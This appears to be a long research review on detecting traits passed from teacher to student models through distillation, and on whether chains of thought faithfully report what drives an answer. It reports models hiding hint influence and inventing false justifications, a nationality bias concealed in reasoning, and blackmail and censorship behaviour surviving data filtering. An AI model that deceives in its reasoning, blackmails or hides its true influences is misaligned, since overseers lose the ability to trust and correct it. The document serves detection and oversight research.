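Someone who has a fine-tuned model but not its training data can look at the weights instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* introduces a method called the weight lens, which needs the student's LoRA update, the base model and a list of candidate words. For each word w, it finds a direction τ(w) by comparing the base model's internal vector for that word with the average for the other candidates. The word's score is

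score(w) = Σ |τ(w)ᵀ ΔW|²

where ΔW is the LoRA update to one matrix and the sum runs over the matrices that write to the residual stream in a range of later layers. A word scores highly if the update can push the stream strongly along that word's direction. Suppose that an update has the rows (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0.1). A word with direction (1, 0) scores 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, while a word with direction (0, 1) scores only 0.01.

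One test used 30 students of Qwen3-VL-8B, each with a preference for one of three animals or three colours. The candidates were 12,688 English words, so nobody had to suspect a particular trait beforehand. The right word ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, the top word was close in meaning, with "kitten" first for the five cat students and "turquoise" first for one of the teal students.

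The weight lens identified the trait more often than the students' own answers did. Among 30 possible answers, it ranked the trait first for 25 students. Ranking the same answers by how much their log probability rose during training put the trait first for only 5 students, because related answers such as "hawk" for an eagle student often rose more.

Some word always ranks first, even for a model with no trait, so the researchers compared each student's scores with those of ten neutral students, trained on numbers from a teacher without a preference. The highest standardised score separated students with a trait from neutral ones almost perfectly. At a threshold that detected 90% of the students with a trait, the test flagged none of the ten neutral students. With only ten neutral students, however, a test with a false-alarm rate as high as 26% would still flag none of them about 5% of the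 time.

The lens did worse on the 19 students whose teachers had been told to hate something. The hated thing never reached the top ten and had a median rank of 1,033, behind words such as "coward" and "stressful". A modified score ranked "disgusting" first for all 19. Repeatedly removing the top word's direction and ranking the rest again, up to 20 times, revealed the hated thing for 10 of the 19.

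Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, need no word list, but they need several datasets from the same teacher. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the base model separately on each dataset and looks for a change that is nearly the same every time. The idea is that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes, while the skills a student learns vary with the task. The estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

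S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight update and S contains the variances and covariances of the updates across datasets. Suppose that four updates contain 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 units of the trait and 7, 5, 3 and 1 units of a skill. The average update contains four times as much of the skill as of the trait. The two amounts are uncorrelated here, so applying S⁻¹ simply divides each average by its variance. This gives 1 / 0.01 = 100 for the trait and 4 / 5 = 0.8 for the skill.

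In tests with animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered the trait without any labels, and removing the direction suppressed the preference while barely affecting task performance. To find out what the direction means, a developer exaggerates it until the model mentions the trait in unrelated answers. STIFLE always returns some direction, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure. It can fail if the trait is useful for the tasks or transfers unevenly between datasets. They regard uneven transfer as mostly harmless because students would not reliably inherit such a trait, but this argument is less reassuring for a trait that is dangerous in only one situation.

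### What each method needs

A detector can work without identifying the trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compared the filtered records of a biased AI agent with those of its base model on the same prompts. A classifier that only counted words separated the two sets perfectly. The biased agent's plans were about 9 to 14 words long, while the base model's were about 65. From this result, a developer would know that the two sources differ, but not whether the difference is dangerous.

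| Method | Training data | Student's weights | List of candidates | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | Yes | No | No | Base model |
| Weight lens | No | Yes | Yes, but a dictionary will do | Base model and neutral students |
| STIFLE | Several datasets from one teacher | Yes, one student per dataset | No | Base model |
| Word-count classifier | Yes | No | No | Clean data for the same prompts |
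| Questioning the student | No | No | Yes | Answers from the original model |

A company that buys synthetic data could use SALVE before training anything, if it has the teacher's base model. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model would usually have to use the weight lens or ask the model questions.

### False alarms from a list of 50 traits

Testing for many suspected traits makes false alarms more likely. Suppose that a developer has a list of 50 traits and that each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance that a clean model fails at least one is

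1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395

or about 40%. To keep the overall chance near 5%, each test can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, since 1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049. Tests for similar traits, such as crimson and scarlet, tend to fail together, which makes the overall rate somewhat lower.

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common the traits are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a trait on the list and the tests catch 90 of them.

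| | 1% per test | 0.1% per test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean models that raise an alarm | 3,910 | 483 |
| Models with a trait that raise an alarm | 90 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2% | 16% |

The right-hand column is optimistic, because a stricter test would probably miss more of the real traits.

The problem is larger with a dictionary of 12,688 words. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 50 would typically lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 12,688 about 3.9. A score of 3.5 would therefore be unusual for a word chosen in advance but not for the highest-scoring word in the dictionary. The weight lens corrects for this by comparing each student's highest score with the highest scores of neutral students on the same list.

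### Filtering the data and changing the teacher

Deleting the suspicious examples after detecting a trait often fails to stop its transmission. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, fine-tuned a teacher to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories and kept only the answers that another model judged safe. A student trained on these answers chose unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 20.3% before training and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that even text contradicting a preference can transmit it. Paraphrases written by a dolphin-loving model raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference.

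Filtering also fails with more realistic data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three quirks of its Gemini models. The models expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told them they were wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

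The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo, another model family, and varied which model wrote the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not with the original Olmo answers, which came from two other models. Negative emotion depended little on which model wrote the answers and fell when the prompts changed.

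Next, the team changed the answers to only some of the prompts. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo answers | The trait appears |
| Olmo answers | Gemini's answers | The trait does not appear |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | The trait remains |

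Deleting examples leaves a gap, which the student seems to fill by generalising from the teacher's other answers. Replacement answers show it a different way to behave. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini's readiness to role-play is what transfers and that the blackmail follows from it, but the team does not know which features of the remaining data carry the traits.

The team counts its results as evidence against ordinary subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The students also showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so they did not simply copy them. The Pythia experiments showed that transfer does not require shared weights. But the answers here were meaningful text, so a trait could also have passed through mild or related forms of the same behaviour.

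*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the comparison with public models. Training on answers from a Gemma model raised a Nemotron model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts from the set of 20,000 left the rate at 26%, while keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with another model's reduced it to 8.7%. Blackmail did not transfer to a Qwen base model, so the effect also depends on the student model.

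The contrast was even clearer for political censorship. A filter for sensitive topics about China flagged only 4 of 20,000 answers from a Qwen model. After training on the rest, a Llama student denied about 35% of documented facts on such topics, up from about 1%. When Conmy added 660 prompts on these topics with honest answers from another model, the rate fell to about 5%.

Replacing answers in this way requires knowing which topics matter, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that doesn't require this knowledge. It penalises the student for departing from the base model's probabilities, most strongly at the start of fine-tuning. In models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, this reduced transfer more than paraphrasing the data or freezing layers did. A stronger penalty also made the student learn less of the intended task.

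### Acting on a detection

Detecting a trait can justify discarding a dataset, choosing another teacher or going back to an earlier model. None of these steps requires explaining the numbers, and a false alarm only means replacing the data or model unnecessarily. Filtering often fails, so discarding everything the teacher wrote is safer than discarding only the examples that look suspicious. A negative result is a weaker basis for a decision, since SALVE missed most of the preferences that came from steering vectors.

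A detection is also weak evidence about what a student will do, because the effect of the same data can depend on the training method. SALVE recovered the teacher's animal from datasets that hardly changed the preferences of two Llama models under the usual training method. The preferences transferred when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt during training and testing, or trained only the input embeddings. The strength of a trait's steering vector helps predict which preferences will transfer, but only for the trait tested. Zhao and Zhong point out that training can also strengthen related traits, which a test for the teacher's trait alone can miss.

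The forecast can even get the direction of the change wrong. The biased agent's visible actions were less consequential than the base model's, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious, but unsafe behaviour transferred. The weight lens detected disgust in the students of a teacher told to hate cats. But when asked which animal they loved, those students named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model.

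## What a chain of thought can report about an arbitrary tendency

The detection methods described so far examine a model's data or weights from outside. A simpler approach is to read the model's chain of thought. When a behaviour has an accidental cause, this text can fail to explain it in three ways. Suppose a model picks 7 when a user asks for a number from 1 to 10.

- Omission: the prompt mentions that the user's lucky number is 7, and this affects the answer, but the chain of thought leaves it out.
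- Invention: the chain of thought gives a reason that played no part, such as the model's birthday.
- Lack of access: the preference comes from the weights, and the model has no means of putting that cause into words.

A model that lacks access to a cause may also invent one, so the failures can occur together. Most research has tested for omission because it is easiest to measure.

### Hint tests

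Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it names what in fact caused the answer. The standard test plants a known cause in the prompt:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

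In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few solved examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

Two years later, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

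In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up a false argument for the wrong answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for invented justifications without planting a hint. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", ten times each. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself, so at least one of its arguments must be wrong. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question.

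| Model | Unfaithful pairs (of 7,400) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 16.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 3.2% |

The models often changed the facts to fit the answer. One gave release dates for the same film that ranged from 1987 to 2013. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts then determine the answer. But they could partly read the bias from the model's internal activity before the reasoning began, which suggests that in some cases the answer came first.

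### Results for 2026 models

Models that work as agents get information from emails, files and web pages as well as from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source affects how faithful the chain of thought is in 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The prompts contained signs of the user's preferences, for instance that the user was politically conservative. Some stated the preference directly, and others left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

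The test is stricter than the usual one, because the chain of thought has to state that the model is adapting its answer to the preference. Merely mentioning the preference is not enough. The share of all answers that follow the preference without such a statement is

unreported influence = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that report it)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those report it, the unreported influence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

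All 15 models reported the influence less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when the preference came from a tool result than from a user message. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. A system prompt instruction to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap in unreported influence in seven models and widened it in four. In the Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unreported influence from user messages rose.

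Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to judge from a transcript whether an answer had been adapted to the user. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Access to the chain of thought improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. A weaker judge gained slightly more from it in both cases.

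Comparable figures for the leading closed models are harder to get. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models show only a summary of their reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may still have been in the full reasoning.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

A chain of thought can leave out a hint without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a transformer combines many influences in parallel, so any short text about this process has to leave some out. They distinguish incompleteness, which is leaving out a cause, from unfaithfulness, which is misdescribing the process.

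To test whether models omit the hint only because they have to be selective, researchers sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. If selectivity is the only reason, this probability should rise with k. With the professor hint and 16 samples, it reached almost 0.9 in Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 in two Llama models. When the hint was in the question's metadata, or when black squares marked the suggested answer, more samples made little difference in any of the models.

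The figure of 0.9 is less reassuring than it looks. If each chain of thought independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 does is

1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89

Someone who reads only one chain of thought would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, so it does not lack access to it, but a single chain of thought is not a reliable report.

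Zaman and Srivastava have stronger evidence that a chain of thought can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. They made models unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer, although none of them mentioned the hint. Part of the hint's influence also passed through the chain of thought.

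A hint could change a model's answer by nudging its reasoning at each step. While writing a chain of thought, a model makes many small choices about which fact to bring up, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider. Suppose a chain of thought has 21 such choices and the model gives whichever answer most of them favour. Without a hint, each choice has a 50% chance of favouring answer C, so the model answers C half the time. If the hint raises that chance to 60%, the model answers C about 83% of the time, even if no single step looks strange or mentions the hint.

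An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 supports this account. Researchers took chains of thought that had led to a hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the start of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model generally reached the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, so the influence had built up gradually in the text. When asked to find the error, even leading models that could easily answer the questions often accepted the flawed reasoning. The cause is therefore spread through the chain of thought, much as a behaviour can be spread through a network.

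### What hint tests leave out

A hint test works because the researcher knows the cause, can remove it for comparison, and has put it where the model can read it. The model can pass without knowing anything about itself, because it only has to mention a sentence in its prompt.

None of this holds for a bias in the weights, because the prompt contains no sentence for the model to mention, and the researcher usually cannot remove the bias to see what the model would otherwise have answered. A model that reports every hint could still be unable to report that it tends to answer yes, or that it prefers owls. Hint tests therefore measure omission and some kinds of invention, but not access to causes in the weights.

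The experiments with reversed questions come closer to testing an arbitrary tendency, because the bias towards yes or no is in the model. They can show that an argument is wrong without identifying the cause of the answer. But they only work for questions with logically related answers, and many arbitrary choices have no right answer.

### Picking a random number

Picking a random number is the clearest example of an arbitrary choice. Every number in the range is a valid answer and the prompt favours none of them, so any preference must come from the model.

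Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for random numbers 75,600 times, in seven languages and at six temperatures. For numbers from 1 to 10, every model chose 7 most often overall, and GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose it about 80% of the time. The most common answer sometimes changed with the language. DeepSeek-R1 chose 5 most often in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 chose 8 most often in Chinese and Russian.

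Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. For each number n,

P(n) = probability of writing n × probability of stopping after n

The second factor is necessary because an answer of 17 also begins with 1. Ansari then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 and measured how far they were from uniform:

distance = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

Here N is the size of the range. The distance is 0 if all numbers are equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, its maximum is 29/30, or about 0.967, which it reaches when the model always picks the same number.

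Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to follow requests. The tuned version was further from uniform in all 15 pairs. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 |
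| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 99.96%, although its base model had shown no preference for 17. In Qwen3-1.7B, tuning replaced a preference for 17 with one for 15. Tuning consistently made the choice more predictable, but the base model's preferences did not predict which number the tuned model would favour.

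Some of the preferences have a plausible source in human behaviour. Ansari cites surveys in which 1,770 people were asked for a digit and 28.4% chose 7, so a model could have learned to prefer 7 from text. That does not explain why one model prefers 14 and another 15.

### The reasons models give

DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought before it picks a number, and Coronado-Blázquez recorded the methods it considered.

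| Method | Approximate share of chains of thought |
|---|---|
| Running a random-number function in Python | 60% |
| Rolling dice, flipping coins or similar | 60% |
| Choosing by instinct | 60% |
| Converting a word into a number | 50% |
| Using the date or time | 30% |
| Using personal details such as a birthday | 30% |
| Using digits of π | 10% |

The model could not run code, had no clock and has no birthday. Yet it sometimes reported the result of a Python function, and in one case it gave its birthday as the 15th of the month. These are inventions. The number that the chain of thought settled on also often differed from the final answer, so even a sincere-looking choice could be a poor guide to the output. (This was a small 2025 version of the model with 14 billion weights.)

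Some of the invented reasons may still have affected the answer. In one example, the model gave the time as 3:14:23, divided 23 by 5 and answered with the remainder, 3. If the answer did follow from this calculation, the chain of thought correctly describes the last step. But the model had no clock, so its choice of 23 was arbitrary. A chain of thought can move an unexplained choice to an earlier step without explaining it.

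Asking a model afterwards why it made a choice adds another problem, because it may not have made the choice until someone asked about it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model has to choose a secret number, reply only "DONE" and reveal the number several turns later. If the software uses greedy decoding until the final question, every game is identical up to that point. If it then samples the last answer, the model may reveal 7 in one game and 4 in another. Any secret choice made earlier would have been the same in every game, so it cannot explain the difference.

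If a model gives 7 a probability of 80% and 4 a probability of 5%, whether it answers 4 depends on a random draw made by sampling software outside the network. The model could at most report the probabilities, because it has no information about why the draw came out as it did.

### The comparison with a hash function

A comment on the forum LessWrong compares a model's arbitrary choices to a hash function and suggests that asking about the thinking behind them makes little sense. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. The program for a standard hash function such as SHA-256 is short, but nobody knows a shorter way to explain a particular output than running the program.

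The comparison shows that a short mechanism need not give a reason for its output, as with the favourite tokens of untrained transformers. The comparison also leads to predictions that researchers can check.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 30 in 18 ways, and 17 was the most common answer to all but two of the prompts. A hash function would give unrelated answers to different wordings of the same question. Changing the range had a much larger effect than changing the wording. When they asked for a number from 1 to 40, only 2% of the model's answers were 17.

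Ansari found rules that partly predict which number a model will pick from a range, whereas a hash function's output follows no simple rule. Tuned models almost never pick the first or last number, and they avoid round numbers. For numbers from 1 to 30, multiples of 10 had about 6% of the probability that a uniform choice would give them. But ruling out 1, 10, 20 and 30 still leaves 26 candidates, and keeping only odd numbers, which not all models prefer in this range, would leave 14.

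Huang and Liu could do something close to steering Qwen3-4B towards a chosen output by switching off a single neuron while the model picked a number from 1 to 40. They used prompt wordings that had played no part in selecting the neuron. Nobody can steer a hash function towards a chosen output by adjusting one internal value.

| Model | Answers of 17 | Answers of 17 with one neuron off |
|---|---|---|
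| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 95% |

Switching off any of 100 other neurons raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.3 percentage points. The same search found no suitable neuron in Qwen3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B, so this kind of control is not always available.

The effects were also regular. For each of the 18 wordings, Huang and Liu used the other 17 wordings to estimate how a smaller change to the same neuron would shift the probabilities of all 30 numbers. These estimates had 89% less error than assuming no change. But they failed to predict the only case in which the most likely number changed, where the probability of 17 fell from 59.6% to 49.2% and that of 15 rose from 40.4% to 50.7%. A small, predictable shift can therefore change the answer when two numbers are nearly tied, as rounding errors can.

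The hash comparison is therefore too strong for the tendency as a whole. The short description "This model answers 17" correctly predicts nearly all of the tuned Gemma model's answers for this range, while no such description exists for the outputs of a hash function. The comparison is a better fit for the question of why the favourite is 17. Huang and Liu leave open where the preference comes from and which minimal circuit produces it, and the neuron they found can be used to control the choice but doesn't explain the preference for 17. Unlike a hash function, a language model was not designed to resist such explanations, so a shorter account may still exist.

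### Reporting trained tendencies

Models can sometimes describe tendencies that are in their weights. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options in economic decisions or writing insecure code. The examples never described the behaviour in words, but when asked about themselves, the models described their choices as risky or their code as insecure.

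An experiment with loan applications had the opposite result. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American one. After about 150 training steps, it followed this rule for 99.5% of new applicants, but nationality never appeared as a factor in its reasoning. The applicant's nationality was mentioned in 43.9% of cases, hardly more than the 42.8% before training, and usually only in a summary of the application. In one case, the model approved a Canadian whose expenses exceeded their income, and its stated reason was that the deficit was too small to matter.

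The reasoning did affect the decision. When the researchers changed the nationality in the prompt but kept the reasoning, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, partly because the reasoning often came close to stating the conclusion. Still, this result means that nationality affected the decision largely by shaping the arguments, as in the account of nudged reasoning.

Two differences may explain why these results conflict. Betley and colleagues asked models directly about their tendencies, while the loan researchers read the reasoning behind individual decisions. The trained behaviours also differed. A model probably already has an internal representation of risk or insecure code, linked to the words for it, and fine-tuning may only strengthen that representation. It is less likely to have a ready-made concept of favouring Canadians in loan decisions. On this view, a model could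 easily report a preference for the number 17, but only if that preference had become linked to words about the model's own preferences.

Without special training, models' reports about their own tendencies seem to be partly accurate. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two options described by several attributes. They fitted a statistical model to each language model's earlier choices, and it predicted new choices well. They then identified the attribute that best explained each choice. The attribute the language model named as most important matched that one only imperfectly. Freedman and Toni conclude that models have a limited ability to report what drives their decisions.

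A model may also describe itself correctly by using general knowledge rather than self-knowledge. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, controlled for this by training one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. The first model's predictions were more accurate, so it must have used information that was not in the data. When the researchers changed its behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is evidence that a model can use information about itself to predict what it would do, but it is not evidence that the model can explain why.

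### Explanations that change with the preference

Subliminal learning is a hard case because the student model picks up a teacher's preference from training data that contain no reference to it. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) studied this in models that process images and text. The researchers trained a teacher to choose pictures of one animal, then had it count shapes in unrelated images and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. They trained one student on these images and numbers, and a control student on the same images with numbers from a teacher that had no preference.

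The effect was strongest for pandas in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student chose the panda from six animal pictures 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control student.

Hatami and colleagues then asked both students and the biased teacher to explain their choices. They removed animal names and the letters that labelled the pictures, then measured how many of the remaining content words each student shared with the teacher. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means the same words, the student scored 8.1 and the control student 4.9. To check whether different choices explained the gap, they also looked at the 334 cases in which all three models had chosen the same picture, where the scores were 14.5 and 8.8. The student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168 of these cases, the control student's was closer in 71, and the two tied in 95.

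Hatami and colleagues point out that this does not show the teacher's reasoning passed to the student, because changing the weights can affect many outputs at once. The similarity was also low overall, and the comparison covers the setting with the strongest transfer.

Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about self-reports. The numbers changed both the student's choices and the way it explained them, so the explanation is not independent evidence of the preference. Two models may explain a choice in similar words because the same data influenced them, not because they have the same reason. Cloud and colleagues also showed that chains of thought can pass on a trait they never mention, so reading them may not reveal it.

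### What a faithful report would look like

If a model usually picks 7 and nothing in the prompt favours it, a faithful report could be "I lean towards 7 and know of no reason." The report contains one claim about a tendency and another about its cause, and researchers can test them separately.

To test whether a model can report its tendency, researchers could ask it in a separate conversation how often it would pick each number, then compare the answer with probabilities calculated by Ansari's method. If the model gives 80% for 7 and the calculated figure is 79%, the report is accurate. But a preference for 7 is so well known that a model could guess it. A better test would use a model that prefers an unusual number, or change the favourite by fine-tuning and check whether the report changes too. As in *Looking Inward*, a second model trained on the same examples would show how well the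 first model's choices can be predicted from outside.

*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test of the reasons a model gives, in which researchers change the factors given as decisive in its chain of thought and check whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. For instance, if a model attributes its choice of number to the user's date of birth, a different date should lead to a different number.

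A model's claim that it knows no reason for a tendency needs another kind of check, because the model could learn to write this every time. Researchers would have to mix prompts that contain a known cause with prompts that don't.

| Situation | Faithful report | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives 7 as the user's lucky number, and this changes the answer to 7 | Names the lucky number | Gives no reason (omission) |
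| Nothing in the prompt favours a number, and the model usually picks 7 | Reports a lean towards 7 and no known reason | Cites the time on a clock (invention) |
| Fine-tuning has changed the favourite from 7 to 14 | Reports a lean towards 14 | Still reports a lean towards 7 (lack of access) |

The prompts without a known cause are essential, because pressure to report causes can produce false reports. In 9,154 trials with 11 leading models, researchers tested an explicit instruction to identify and report hints. Given this instruction, the models reported a hint in 68.2% of cases where there was none. The instruction also lowered their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them more likely to follow the hints.
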